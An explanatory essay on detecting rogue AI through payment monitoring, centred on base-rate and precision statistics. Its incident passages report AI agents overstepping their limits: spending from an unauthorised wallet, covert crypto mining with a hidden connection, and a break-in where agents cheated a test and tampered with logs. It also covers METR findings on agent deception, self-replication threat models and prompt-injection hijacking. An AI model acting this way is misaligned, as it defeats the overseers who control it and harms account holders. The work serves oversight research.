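# Base rates and false alarms in searching for rogue AI among legitimate AI agent accounts

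## What a payment monitor would be looking for

Payment monitoring is the automatic screening of transactions for signs of fraud, money laundering and other crime. Banks, card networks and exchanges already do it, largely because the law requires it. Now that AI agents have begun to spend money, some writers on AI governance have proposed using the same systems to monitor them. The aim is partly to catch ordinary misuse and, more ambitiously, to find an AI system that has escaped human control and is paying for its own operation.

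If rogue AI systems exist, they are presumably few compared with legitimate agents. Suppose that AI agents use 10 million accounts with permission, that rogue AI runs 10 of these, and that a detector catches 80% of the 10. These numbers are assumptions for illustration, not estimates. Under them, a monitor would have to find 10 accounts among 10 million, nearly all of which are legitimate.

### Agents that can pay

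An AI agent is a program built around a language model that carries out a task over many steps, such as searching the web, running code, filling in forms and operating other software. To let an agent make payments, the person or company running it connects it to a card, bank account or cryptocurrency wallet, often with a limit on the amount or purpose. The agent can then buy what the task requires, such as groceries or an hour of rented computer time.

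In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Denton (2025) noted that Visa, Mastercard and PayPal had all announced plans to build payments into agents, and expected that agents would routinely get limited spending power. Technical standards for this now exist. *The Agent Economy*, a post by the software vendor Splunk, describes three families of them: x402 for tiny payments between machines, AP2 for payments a person has mandated, and ACP for online shopping by agents. A mandate here is a digitally signed record of what the person has allowed the agent to buy.

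A sanctioned agent account is an account, card or wallet that an AI agent uses with permission from both the account holder and the payment provider. "Sanctioned" here always means permitted, although bankers also use the word for people on a government blacklist. If a customer gives an AI assistant the password to a current account but the bank's terms forbid this, the account is not sanctioned.

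### What counts as rogue

In this search, a rogue AI is an AI system that is outside the control of its developer and operator and pursues goals they did not set and would not approve. Newspapers use the word "rogue" much more loosely. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to the word altogether, as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and hides the real issues. The objection has some merit, and checking each incident against the definition addresses it.

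Grigera Naón (2026), in the Fortune article *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds*, describes an internal research model at OpenAI that was updating a cryptocurrency trading app in June 2026. After failing to get free tokens for a test, the model paid the fees from a funded wallet that it had no permission to use. The tokens belonged to a test network and had little real-world value. By the definition above, this is overreach and not rogue AI, because the model spent funds without authority but was pursuing the goal its operator had set.

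A case from earlier in the year comes closer. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), a research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba found that ROME, an agent they were training, had attempted to mine cryptocurrency and had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, both without being told to. ROME was therefore pursuing a goal its developers had not set, and that goal was to acquire something valuable. But this happened during training, where it set off the team's security alarms, and the team then tightened the restrictions on the model. The loss of control that the definition also requires was therefore brief, if it happened at all.

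The best-known incident of 2026 came in July, when OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reported testimony that the agents had worked out how to cheat on a cybersecurity test and then spent days trying to hide it, partly by interfering with logs. This was much further outside anyone's control than a test wallet, but it had little to do with payments, and a break-in need not leave any trace in payment data.

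*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. The first two have happened, while the last two remain hypothetical, though Sourbut thinks they may be near. A payment monitor would mostly look for full escape, because a system that has left its developer's computers needs others to run on, and somebody has to pay for them.

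Four sorts of account lie close to the target without being it.

An agent may be hijacked through prompt injection. An attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user, spending the user's money. Splunk points out in its post that a signed mandate doesn't prevent this, because the attack corrupts the agent's decision before anything is signed. The agent then pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its operator intended, but the goal is still a human criminal's.

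The agent may also be faulty. In May 2026, an agent assigned to scan a hobbyist computer network rented five very large servers from Amazon and ran up a $6,531 bill in 24 hours (Cross 2026, *AI Agent Blows $6,531 AWS Bill Scanning DN42 Hobby Network*). A server costing $5 to $10 a month would have been enough. In a smaller example from Denton, a journalist's agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs, including a priority fee and a tip, without asking for confirmation.

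A fraudster's agent, by contrast, may be doing exactly what the fraudster wants. An agent that the bank has not approved may also be following its user's instructions, and that user may be an honest customer.

A legitimate agent and a rogue one may look alike in a payment record, even though people can tell them apart in principle. The hobbyist's agent suddenly bought far more computing power than its account had ever needed, with no human approving the purchase, and one would expect roughly the same from a system making copies of itself. Machine-learning researchers call such a case a hard negative, which here means a legitimate account whose behaviour resembles that of a rogue one.

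A rogue AI can use a sanctioned account, because permission belongs to the account, whatever system is using it. The AI might open an account under an invented identity, pay a person to open one, or keep using an account that its operator gave it for legitimate work. In each case the provider's records could show an agent account with its permissions in order, which is why a monitor would search sanctioned accounts at all.

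### Why anyone would look at payments

The concern goes back to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. In July 2023, under an earlier name, it described a threat it called autonomous replication and adaptation, in which an AI agent acquires resources, makes copies of itself and copes with new obstacles. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) quotes two of the steps. The agent makes money, for example through freelance work or cybercrime, and uses the money or other resources to obtain more computing power. In 2024 METR described "rogue replication", in which the copies spread beyond human control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey that draws on METR's 2024 work, adds that copies that earn more efficiently or evade detection better will tend to replace the others. If that is right, the rogue accounts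 that last longest are the ones a monitor is worst at finding.

Later work on replication also considered money. *RepliBench*, a 2025 set of tests from the UK AI Security Institute, divides replication into four abilities: obtaining the model's own weights (the files of numbers that make up the model), installing copies on new machines, obtaining the money or computing power to run them, and keeping them running. Models at the time were good at navigating computing providers' websites and making cryptocurrency transactions, but they completely failed a simulated identity check like those banks run on new customers. That result is old, and the institute expected newer models to score substantially better on the test, so it gives little assurance that current models can't open an account.

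Payments are also convenient to watch. Denton notes that financial activity is quantitative and passes through a small number of large institutions, which can both see and block transactions. An agent that depends on Visa or Stripe can lose its access overnight and get it back if the suspicion proves wrong. Denton's suggestions include a register of wallets controlled by agents, caps on their spending, and a system for flagging unusual transactions and escalating them for review.

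A payment monitor could miss AI systems that steal computing power instead of buying it, or that pay in cryptocurrency. Denton claims that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale in today's economy. The Hugging Face break-in does not fit this claim well, since those agents ran as part of OpenAI's own test and got in by hacking, not by paying. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency* (2025) lists anonymity among the new routes to harm that such access opens, and proposes extending existing fraud-detection systems to cover what agents do on blockchains. Denton argues that most real purchases still touch the regulated system, and that crypto has to pass through an exchange to become ordinary money. That is reasonable for a system that wants to hire people or buy goods, but less so for one that can find a seller of computing power who takes crypto directly.

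METR's view of the danger has changed since 2024. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The study concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust ones to become substantially more plausible within months. The agents could finish some software projects that take human experts days or weeks, but they were markedly weaker at stealth and at anticipating an adversary, the skills a rogue agent would need to hold an account without being detected.

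METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their bounds to finish, or to seem to have finished. It knew of no agent, outside artificial scenarios, that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers call it relatively lightweight and worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so it is weaker evidence than the study of the four companies, for which METR had access to the models themselves.

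None of this is an observed case of a rogue AI with a bank account. A rogue deployment inside an AI company would presumably run on the company's own machines and might never buy anything. METR's findings make it more believable than it was in 2024 that an agent could run without permission, but they provide much less evidence about whether such an agent would buy anything.

### Unapproved agents in American bank accounts

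The closest thing to a field report is an Axios article from October 2026, *Scoop: Unvetted AI agents are accessing U.S. bank accounts* (Mills, 2026). It reported that major US banks were detecting third-party AI agents operating in customers' accounts without the banks' approval. Some agents had contacted call centres or appeared to act independently of the user's request. Morgan Stanley had begun blocking such agents, and JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) also describes banks limiting agents' access. Most banks had allowed, or were moving towards allowing, agents to view accounts but not act in them.

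These agents generally had the customer's permission and used the customer's own login, but they lacked the bank's consent, because most banks require humans to log in to their own accounts. In the terms above, they were unapproved agents using accounts that were not sanctioned. TechRadar's *AI agents are going rogue inside bank accounts*, an opinion piece prompted by the Axios story, blurs the distinction between unapproved and rogue agents. Its headline says that agents are going rogue, but its text concedes that there is no confirmed epidemic of this.

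Mills's sources were mostly anonymous, and the story gives no counts. One bank executive said that banks struggle to tell one agent from another, and to tell whether a user has authorised an agent or the agent has gone rogue and got into the account. A Morgan Stanley spokesperson said on the record that the bank had not observed any "rogue AI agents accessing our platforms". This does not contradict the executive, who described the difficulty of classifying agents but did not claim to have found a rogue one.

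### The four outcomes of a detector

For each account it scores, a detector either raises an alert, which is an automatic flag, or does not, and the account either is or is not run by rogue AI, so there are four possible outcomes. The table below keeps the ten rogue accounts from the running example, eight of them caught, but includes only 7,200 other accounts to keep the numbers small.

| | Alert | Silence | Total |
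|---|---|---|---|
| Rogue accounts | 8 true alerts | 2 misses | 10 |
| Legitimate accounts | 72 false alerts | 7,128 correct silences | 7,200 |
| All accounts | 80 | 7,130 | 7,210 |

The row for legitimate accounts includes every account that rogue AI does not run, even any that a thief has hijacked, so "legitimate" is slightly inaccurate. An alert on a hijacked account would be useful to the bank's fraud department, but it is a false alert in a search for rogue AI.

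Recall is the share of rogue accounts that the detector flags, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of legitimate accounts that it flags, here 72 of 7,200, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that are rogue, here 8 of 80, or 10%.

Recall and the false-positive rate each come from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how many rogue accounts there are compared with legitimate ones. Precision comes from a column, which mixes the two rows, so it depends heavily on the base rate, the share of scored accounts that are truly rogue. That share is about one in 720 in the table but one in a million in the running example, where the same detector would have far lower precision.

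Banks and their software suppliers often use "false-positive rate" to mean the share of alerts that are false. Statisticians use it to mean the share of legitimate cases that are flagged. For the detector in the table, the first figure is 90% and the second is 1%. A bank that complains of a 90% false-positive rate is therefore not flagging nine customers in ten. The opposite mistake is more dangerous for anyone buying a detector, who may take a supplier's truthful claim of a 1% false-positive rate to mean that 99% of alerts will be real. In the table, only 10% are.

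## How rarity and error rates determine the share of true alerts

The running example has 10 million agent accounts, 10 of them rogue. A detector with 80% recall flags 8 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags about 100,000 of the 9,999,990 legitimate accounts. Only 8 of the 100,008 flagged accounts are rogue, so precision is about 0.008%. Precision was 10% in the small table above because there were only 7,200 legitimate accounts alongside the same 10 rogue ones.

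The same calculation works for any numbers. Let p be the base rate, r the recall, f the false-positive rate and q the precision. Among N accounts there are pN rogue ones, and the detector flags prN of them. There are also (1 − p)N legitimate accounts, and the detector flags (1 − p)fN of those. Dividing the true alerts by all the alerts cancels N and leaves:

q = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

This is Bayes' rule applied to alerts. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for monitors of language models, uses the same formula under the name "Precision@π", where π is the base rate.

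Because N cancels, a search for 10 rogue accounts among 10 million has the same precision as a search for one among a million. The number of false alerts still grows with N, and so does the work of reviewing them. When p is very small, 1 − p is practically 1, so precision depends on the ratio of f to pr. Here pr is 8 in 10 million. A false-positive rate of 1% is 12,500 times that, so nearly every alert is false.

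Bayes' rule has a second form, in odds, which is easier to use in one's head. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so a probability of one in a million means odds of 1 to 999,999. Dividing q by 1 − q removes the long denominator and gives:

q/(1 − q) = p/(1 − p) × r/f

The odds that a flagged account is rogue are the odds before the alert multiplied by r/f. This multiplier, called the likelihood ratio, is how many times more likely an alert is for a rogue account than for a legitimate one. For the detector above, it is 0.8 divided by 0.01, or 80. An alert raises the odds from 1 in a million to 80 in a million, or about 1 to 12,500. The flagged account is still almost certainly legitimate, even though evidence that multiplies the odds by 80 is strong by most everyday standards.

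The next table keeps the recall at 80% and lowers the false-positive rate by a factor of ten in each row.

| False-positive rate | False alerts | True alerts | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 8 | 80 | 0.008% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 8 | 800 | 0.08% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 8 | 80,000 | 7.4% |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 8 | 800,000 | 44% |
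| 1 in ten million | 1 | 8 | 8 million | 89% |

In the upper rows, each tenfold cut in f raises precision about tenfold. The gains shrink in the lower rows because precision can't exceed 100%. The counts are averages, so a real search under the last row's conditions might well produce no false alerts, or three.

### The false-positive rate a search can tolerate

Someone planning a monitor would start from the other end, by choosing a precision and asking what false-positive rate it requires. Rearranging the odds form gives:

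f = r × p/(1 − p) × (1 − q)/q

For one true alert per false one, q is a half and the last factor is 1, so the tolerable rate is 0.8 times one in a million, or about 8 in ten million. If the monitor's owner will accept nine false alerts for each true one, the last factor is 9 and the rate can rise to about 7.2 in a million, which produces 72 false alerts. If nine alerts in ten must be true, the rate has to fall to about 9 in a hundred million. At that rate, a search of all 10 million accounts would produce less than one false alert on average.

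Better recall does little to relax these requirements. Suppose that f is 1 in 100,000 and the developers improve the detector until it catches all ten rogue accounts. It then raises 10 true alerts and 100 false ones, so precision rises from 7.4% to 9.1%. If they instead keep recall at 80% and cut f tenfold, precision rises to 44%. The odds that an alert is true are proportional to recall divided by f. Recall can rise only from 80% to 100%, a factor of 1.25, while f can keep falling by factors of ten.

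Giving up some recall to reduce false alerts can even be worthwhile. Most detectors give each account a score and raise an alert when the score passes a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces both true and false alerts. If it halved the recall to 40% but cut f from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million, the search would yield 4 true alerts and 10 false ones, for a precision of 29%. It would also miss six rogue accounts instead of two, which may outweigh the gain in precision if one missed account could do great harm. Precision measures how likely an alert is to be true and doesn't count the rogue accounts that never trigger one.

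### Weight of evidence

Multiplying odds by likelihood ratios is awkward when the numbers run to millions, but taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. *A. M. Turing's Statistical Work in World War II* (Good, 1979) describes how Alan Turing devised this method for codebreaking in 1940 and 1941, when I. J. Good was his main statistical assistant. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is called the weight of evidence, a phrase the philosopher Charles Peirce had already used in 1878. Turing's unit was the ban, which stands for a factor of ten, and for daily work he used the deciban, a tenth of a ban. The ban was named after Banbury, the town where the codebreakers' scoring sheets were printed. In base 2 the unit is the bit, which stands for a doubling of the odds and equals about 3 decibans.

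*Weight of Evidence*, a later survey by Good, states that the initial log-odds plus the weight of evidence equals the final log-odds. Odds of one in a million are −60 decibans and even odds are 0, so a monitor needs 60 decibans of evidence to move an account from one-in-a-million odds of being rogue to even odds. That is a likelihood ratio of a million, or about 20 bits, since 20 doublings multiply the odds by 1,048,576. An alert from the detector with a 1% false-positive rate supplies 19 decibans. With a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, an alert supplies 49 decibans, which is still 11 fewer than the monitor needs.

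The scale also separates small probabilities that look alike as percentages. Arbital's *Bayes' rule*, an online guide, recommends log-odds partly because they don't compress differences near 0 and 1. Going from one in a million to one in a thousand takes 30 decibans, as does going from one in a thousand to even odds, but the first change would be invisible on a chart of percentages.

I. J. Good thought that a deciban, a factor of about 5/4 in the odds, was roughly the smallest weight of evidence that human judgement can perceive. Raising the detector's recall from 80% to 100% multiplies the likelihood ratio by 5/4, so by Good's standard it would make alerts only just noticeably more convincing. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would add ten decibans, about ten times as much evidence.

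One of Good's examples shows how much evidence 60 decibans is. In it, a die is either fair or loaded so that it lands on six a third of the time. A six is twice as likely from the loaded die, so each six adds 3 decibans to the case for loading. Any other number is slightly more likely from the fair die and subtracts about 1. If someone starts out thinking that the chance of loading is one in a million, 20 sixes in a row bring them to even odds. A loaded die usually won't produce such a run. It yields about a third of a deciban per throw on average, so reaching 60 decibans would take around 170 throws.

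A payment record might likewise supply many small pieces of evidence, such as the hour of a purchase, the seller or the amount. Their weights can simply be added only if the pieces are independent both among rogue accounts and among legitimate ones. A large purchase of computing power and an unusual burst of spending are often the same event, so adding both weights would count it twice.

Turing also noticed that if a hypothesis is false, the average likelihood ratio in its favour is exactly 1, which limits how often strong evidence can mislead. In the die example, a fair die gives a factor of 2 one time in six and a factor of 4/5 five times in six, which averages to 1. At most one legitimate account in a million can therefore show evidence with a ratio of a million or more, because otherwise those accounts alone would push the average above 1. Among 10 million legitimate accounts, that allows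 at most ten on average. The limit applies only when the ratios are correct, but a detector's developers have to estimate them from data about how rogue accounts behave, and nobody has such data.

### Axelsson's intrusion alarms

This problem arose in computer security in the 1990s, when companies began to install software that searched computer logs for signs of a break-in. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) worked out how well such software would have to perform. A longer journal version, *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), compared that requirement with the performance of detectors at the time.

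Axelsson imagined a small site with a few tens of workstations, a few servers, a couple of dozen users and one security officer, who probably had other duties. Such a site might log 1,000,000 audit records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day and, based on an earlier study of the traces that attacks leave in logs, ten records per attempt. Intrusions would then account for 20 of the million records, a base rate of 2 in 100,000. Grouping the records in tens gives the same rate, with 2 intrusions among 100,000 events a day.

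With a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per event, the site would have about one false alarm a day. If the software caught every intrusion, it would also raise two true alarms a day, so about 66% of alarms would be real. If it caught a more realistic 70% of intrusions, the share would be 58%. If the false-alarm rate rose to 1 in 1,000, the site would get 100 false alarms a day and at best two true ones, so only about 2% of alarms would be real. Axelsson judged that nobody would then care when the alarm went off. He concluded that the ability to suppress false alarms limits an intrusion detector more than the ability to recognise intrusions, and that the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 100,000 or lower.

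Axelsson acknowledged that his figure of two intrusions a day was a guess. He also thought a security officer would stop trusting alarms once half of them were false, but he acknowledged that this relied on studies of operators of power stations, paper mills and ships, because nobody had tested it in computer security. A false-alarm rate means little unless the reader knows whether it is per record, per event or per day of one user's activity. These weaknesses affect the exact figure more than the argument. If there were ten intrusions a day instead of two, the site could tolerate a false-alarm rate five times as high for the same precision, but that is still only 1 in 20,000.

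Axelsson then plotted the published results of real detectors against his requirement. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so between one alarm in ten and one in a thousand would have been real. The detectors that looked for unusual behaviour did worst. Some that looked for known attack patterns came close to the target, as did two methods trained on sequences of calls to the operating system. He doubted that all of these results would hold outside the laboratory. The largest test, commissioned by the US military's research agency DARPA, used simulated background traffic, and he suspected it varied too little between training and testing to cause the false alarms that real traffic would.

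A search for rogue agents would be harder by this measure. The base rate in the running example is 20 times lower than Axelsson's, so the false-positive rate also has to be 20 times lower, or about 1 in 2 million, to reach the same precision. His target of 1 in 100,000 gives a precision of only 7.4%, as the table shows.

The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reached a similar result for polygraph tests of government employees. If at most one employee in 1,000 is a serious security risk, then even under optimistic assumptions about the test, for each spy it catches it will also label hundreds or more innocent employees deceptive.

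The absence of an alert can also mislead. In the running example, the accounts that raise no alert include two rogue ones among nearly 10 million, so an unflagged account has about a one-in-five-million chance of being rogue. That chance is low mostly because rogue accounts are rare. It was already one in a million before anybody ran the detector, which reduced it only by a factor of five. Axelsson called this the base-rate fallacy in reverse.

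### Why the answer surprises people

Most people who hear that a detector catches 80% of rogue accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the others would guess that a flagged account is probably rogue, without considering how rare rogue accounts are. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, and its best-known examples involve doctors. The classic test is a breast-cancer screening problem from the physician David Eddy, which *Visualizing the Bayesian 2-test case* sets out. In the screened group, 1% of women have breast cancer, and a mammogram is positive for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. A woman with a positive mammogram therefore has a 7.8% chance of having cancer, but according to *Explaining computation of predictive values*, 95 of 100 physicians put the chance between 70% and 80%.

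The answer is easier to see with whole numbers. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of them test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, about 95 also test positive. So 8 of about 103 positive results are real. This is close to the precision in the fourth row of the table above, but the mammogram has a false-positive rate of nearly one in ten, while the payment monitor needs a rate of one in 100,000 to reach that precision. The rates differ so much because cancer in the screened group is 10,000 times more common than rogue accounts in the running example.

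The physicians answered as they did partly because people easily mistake the probability that a woman with cancer tests positive, which is 80%, for the probability that a woman who tests positive has cancer. *Illusion of knowledge in statistics among clinicians*, which reviews earlier experiments, reports that clinicians often make this mistake and get the right answer only about 10% of the time when the problem is given in percentages.

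Percentages make the swap easier because they leave out the sizes of the groups. 80% and 9.6% look comparable, though the first is a share of 10 women and the second is a share of 990. In 1995 the psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage showed that people reason better when given counts that preserve the base rate. *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency?* applies this result to teaching doctors.

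Most students in one study got the answer wrong even with counts, though. Schulz, Wegwarth and Giese (2025), in *Risk expression using likelihood ratios and natural frequencies in Bayesian inference tasks*, gave 329 medical and psychology students a similar problem about a virus test in two versions. With whole-number counts, 36.2% answered correctly, compared with 21.6% with odds and a likelihood ratio. When the question was about a patient who had tested positive twice, odds did better, with 10.6% correct compared with 4.9% for counts. The most common mistake on a single test with counts was to give the test's recall as the answer. Counts are therefore better for explaining one alert, and odds are better for following evidence as it accumulates.

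Even people who know the mathematics can misjudge how much a low base rate matters. Axelsson described a test that is right for 99% of the sick and 99% of the healthy, for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, and Axelsson admitted that this had surprised him too.

### ROC curves and precision-recall curves

Developers rarely publish a detector's precision at a base rate of one in a million. Some publish accuracy, the share of all accounts that the detector classifies correctly. Accuracy is useless here because a detector that never raises an alert would be 99.9999% accurate in the running example. The area under the ROC curve is more respected, but it also doesn't show what share of alerts would be true, and this flaw is less obvious.

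A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under the curve equals the chance that a randomly chosen rogue account scores higher than a randomly chosen legitimate one. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses.

Neither the true positive rate nor the false positive rate depends on the base rate, so the ROC curve stays the same however rare the rogue accounts are. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) showed this in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* by testing a simulated detector on 1,000 positive cases, first with 1,000 negative ones and then with 10,000. At a threshold that caught half of the positives, false alerts rose from 160 to 1,600 and precision fell from about 75% to about 25%, while the ROC curve did not change.

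The scale of a ROC plot also hides the false-positive rates that matter in a search for ten accounts. On a plot 10 centimetres wide, a rate of 1 in 100,000 lies a thousandth of a millimetre from the left edge, inside the line drawn for the vertical axis. If a detector ranks all ten rogue accounts above 99.9% of the legitimate ones but below the remaining 0.1%, the area under its curve is 0.999, which would look excellent in a paper. But 10,000 legitimate accounts score higher than any rogue one, so no threshold gives a precision above 0.1%.

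A precision-recall curve plots precision on the vertical axis against recall on the horizontal, so the curve is low wherever false alerts far outnumber true ones. A detector that guesses at random has a flat line at the base rate, which is one in a million in the running example. Saito and Rehmsmeier also tested five programs that search a worm's genome for a type of gene, with 111 real genes among more than 13,000 candidates. The program with the highest ROC area, 0.886, had an area of only 0.054 under its precision-recall curve.

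The area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve can favour different detectors. *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006) compares two detectors on a constructed case with 20 positives and 2,000 negatives. The second detector had a larger ROC area than the first (0.875 against 0.813) but a much smaller precision-recall area (0.038 against 0.514). The first detector put more than half of the positives near the top of its list, where an investigator would find them.

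McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, proved that rarity alone is no reason to prefer the area under the precision-recall curve to the area under the ROC curve. The ROC area gives every ranking mistake the same weight, while the precision-recall area gives more weight to mistakes near the top of the ranking. They recommend the ROC area when a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, as in early screening for cancer, and the precision-recall area when false alarms are the main problem. They also warn that the precision-recall area favours improvements in groups where positives are more common. If rogue AI were more common among crypto wallets than bank cards, for example, a detector chosen by this measure might get better at finding it among the wallets but no better among the cards.

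A search for rogue AI doesn't fit neatly into either of their categories, because a miss could do great harm and there are very many false alarms. Their case for using the ROC area in screening depends on the operator being able to set a low threshold and follow up everyone it flags. With 10 million accounts, a low threshold means 100,000 investigations or more, so in practice the operator would investigate only the accounts at the top of the list. That favours the precision-recall view for this search. McDermott and colleagues also distinguish the areas from the curves, and they regard the curves as useful for showing how a detector would perform in use. An operator has to pick one threshold, and the precision and recall at that threshold are more informative than either area.

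Recent work on AI agents shows the same gap. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026), a detector with a ROC area of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6% when 2% of the agents' runs were attacks, and that base rate is 20,000 times one in a million. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision over a range of plausible base rates, since the true one is seldom known. A payment monitor with 80% recall and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 would have a precision of 44% if 100 of the 10 million accounts were rogue, 7.4% if 10 were, and 0.8% if only one was.

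## How many accounts would be scored, and how many could be rogue

The base rate is the least known input to the formula for precision. A developer can estimate a detector's false-positive rate by running it on accounts that are almost certainly legitimate, and its recall, less reliably, by running it on simulated rogue ones. Estimating the base rate requires real-world counts of the accounts agents use and of those run by rogue AI. Payment companies and researchers have published partial figures for the number of agent accounts, but nobody has a figure for how many are rogue.

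### Agents on the card networks

The card networks are the largest place to look and have disclosed the least. Visa's whole network has 5.2 billion credentials, which are card numbers or digital substitutes for them, according to *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026), from the payments news site PYMNTS. *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that Visa processed 281 billion transactions in its latest financial year, but Visa did not disclose how many came from agents. Nearly 50 AI companies were live on the network as partners, and Visa expected to double that number within months. Its chief executive still called agentic commerce "very small" compared with the rest of the business.

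In July 2026 Mastercard cited research that put agents' share of worldwide e-commerce at 0.4% of transactions and 0.2% of their value. If agents also accounted for 0.4% of all the transactions Visa processes, that would be about 1.1 billion a year. The true number is probably lower, because many Visa payments happen in shops, and because in some "agent-mediated" purchases an agent may have found the item and a person paid for it. The number of accounts agents use can't be worked out from either figure. The 10 million accounts in the running example would be about one in every 520 Visa credentials.

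It may also be hard to decide which accounts to count. According to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026), Mastercard wants shopping agents to pay with tokens, which are substitute numbers that stand for a consumer's own card, so the agent's purchases and its owner's go on the same account. A network that recognises the agent's token can score its purchases separately, but a monitor that can't recognise the token would have to score every card. With ten rogue accounts among 5.2 billion, the base rate falls to one in 520 million, and a detector with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 raises 52,000 false alerts along with its eight true ones.

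### Agents that pay in cryptocurrency

Anybody can read a public blockchain, so the counts here are much better. Under the x402 payment protocol, an agent asks a website for data or computing power, the site replies with a price, and the agent signs a payment in a stablecoin, a cryptocurrency token tied to the dollar. A go-between called the facilitator then records the payment on the blockchain and pays the transaction fee.

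Visa and the data firm Artemis counted 109.6 million x402 transactions, worth about $15.0 million, between the protocol's launch in May 2025 and 21 April 2026. The count excludes tests and wash trading, in which people pay themselves to inflate the numbers. The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer system from the companies Stripe and Tempo, handled about 115,000 transactions worth $25,000 in its first few weeks. These totals imply average payments of about 14 and 22 cents, so Visa's remark that the average on both is a fraction of a cent can't be right. Still, Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reported a count by the analysis firm Chainalysis in which more than 87% of payments were for less than 10 cents.

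Estimates of the number of payers vary far more than estimates of the number of payments. Coinbase, the exchange that introduced x402, reported about 69,000 active agents around April 2026, according to the bitcoin news site TFTC. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found 491,587 paying wallets over 280 days on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase started, and 227,133 on the Solana blockchain. *The Web4 Agent Economy* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found only 16,892 on Base in the 30 days ending in early August. The largest count of payments comes from *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis of three blockchains for the blockchain-tracing company TRM Labs.

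| Count | Period | Payments | Value | Payers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa, filtered | May 2025 to April 2026 | 109.6 million | $15.0 million | not given |
| Coinbase, via TFTC | to April 2026 | 165 million | $50 million | 69,000 agents |
| Ling and colleagues, Base only | Sept 2025 to June 2026 | 136.7 million | $44.1 million | 491,587 wallets |
| Jin and colleagues, Base only | 30 days to Aug 2026 | 11.6 million | $0.6 million | 16,892 wallets |
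| Hodge, three blockchains | May 2025 to Sept 2026 | 198.9 million | $52.7 million | not given |

The count of 491,587 includes wallets that paid once in the autumn of 2025, and the count of 16,892 does not, which explains some of the gap. A larger problem is that a wallet may not belong to an agent and its payments may not buy anything. Ling and colleagues traced where the money went and found that 21% of payments on Base were fictitious, because a wallet paid itself or the money circled inside a closed group. Another 64% stayed within a group of linked wallets, and only 15% reached anyone outside. Three wallets that paid almost only themselves made 27 million payments, a fifth of the total, and all stopped within the same two seconds in November 2025. Inflating the number of payments costs very little, since the fees for all 136.7 million came to about $356,000, which the facilitators paid.

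Hodge tried to estimate how much of the trade comes from agents. Removing self-payments, bulk flows and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.6 million. A loose test counted a payer as an agent if its payments averaged under a dollar and varied in size. A strict test also required the pattern to last for months, and the payer either to appear in a public register of agents or to use more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining value by the loose test and 0.6% by the strict one. The true share could be higher because, as Hodge acknowledges, an agent that buys the same service at the same price every time would look like an ordinary script.

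Agent registers don't give a reliable count of active agents. Jin and colleagues counted 386,665 registered identities across 26 blockchains, but *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026), a survey of these payment systems, cites research showing that many registrations are placeholders with no active agent.

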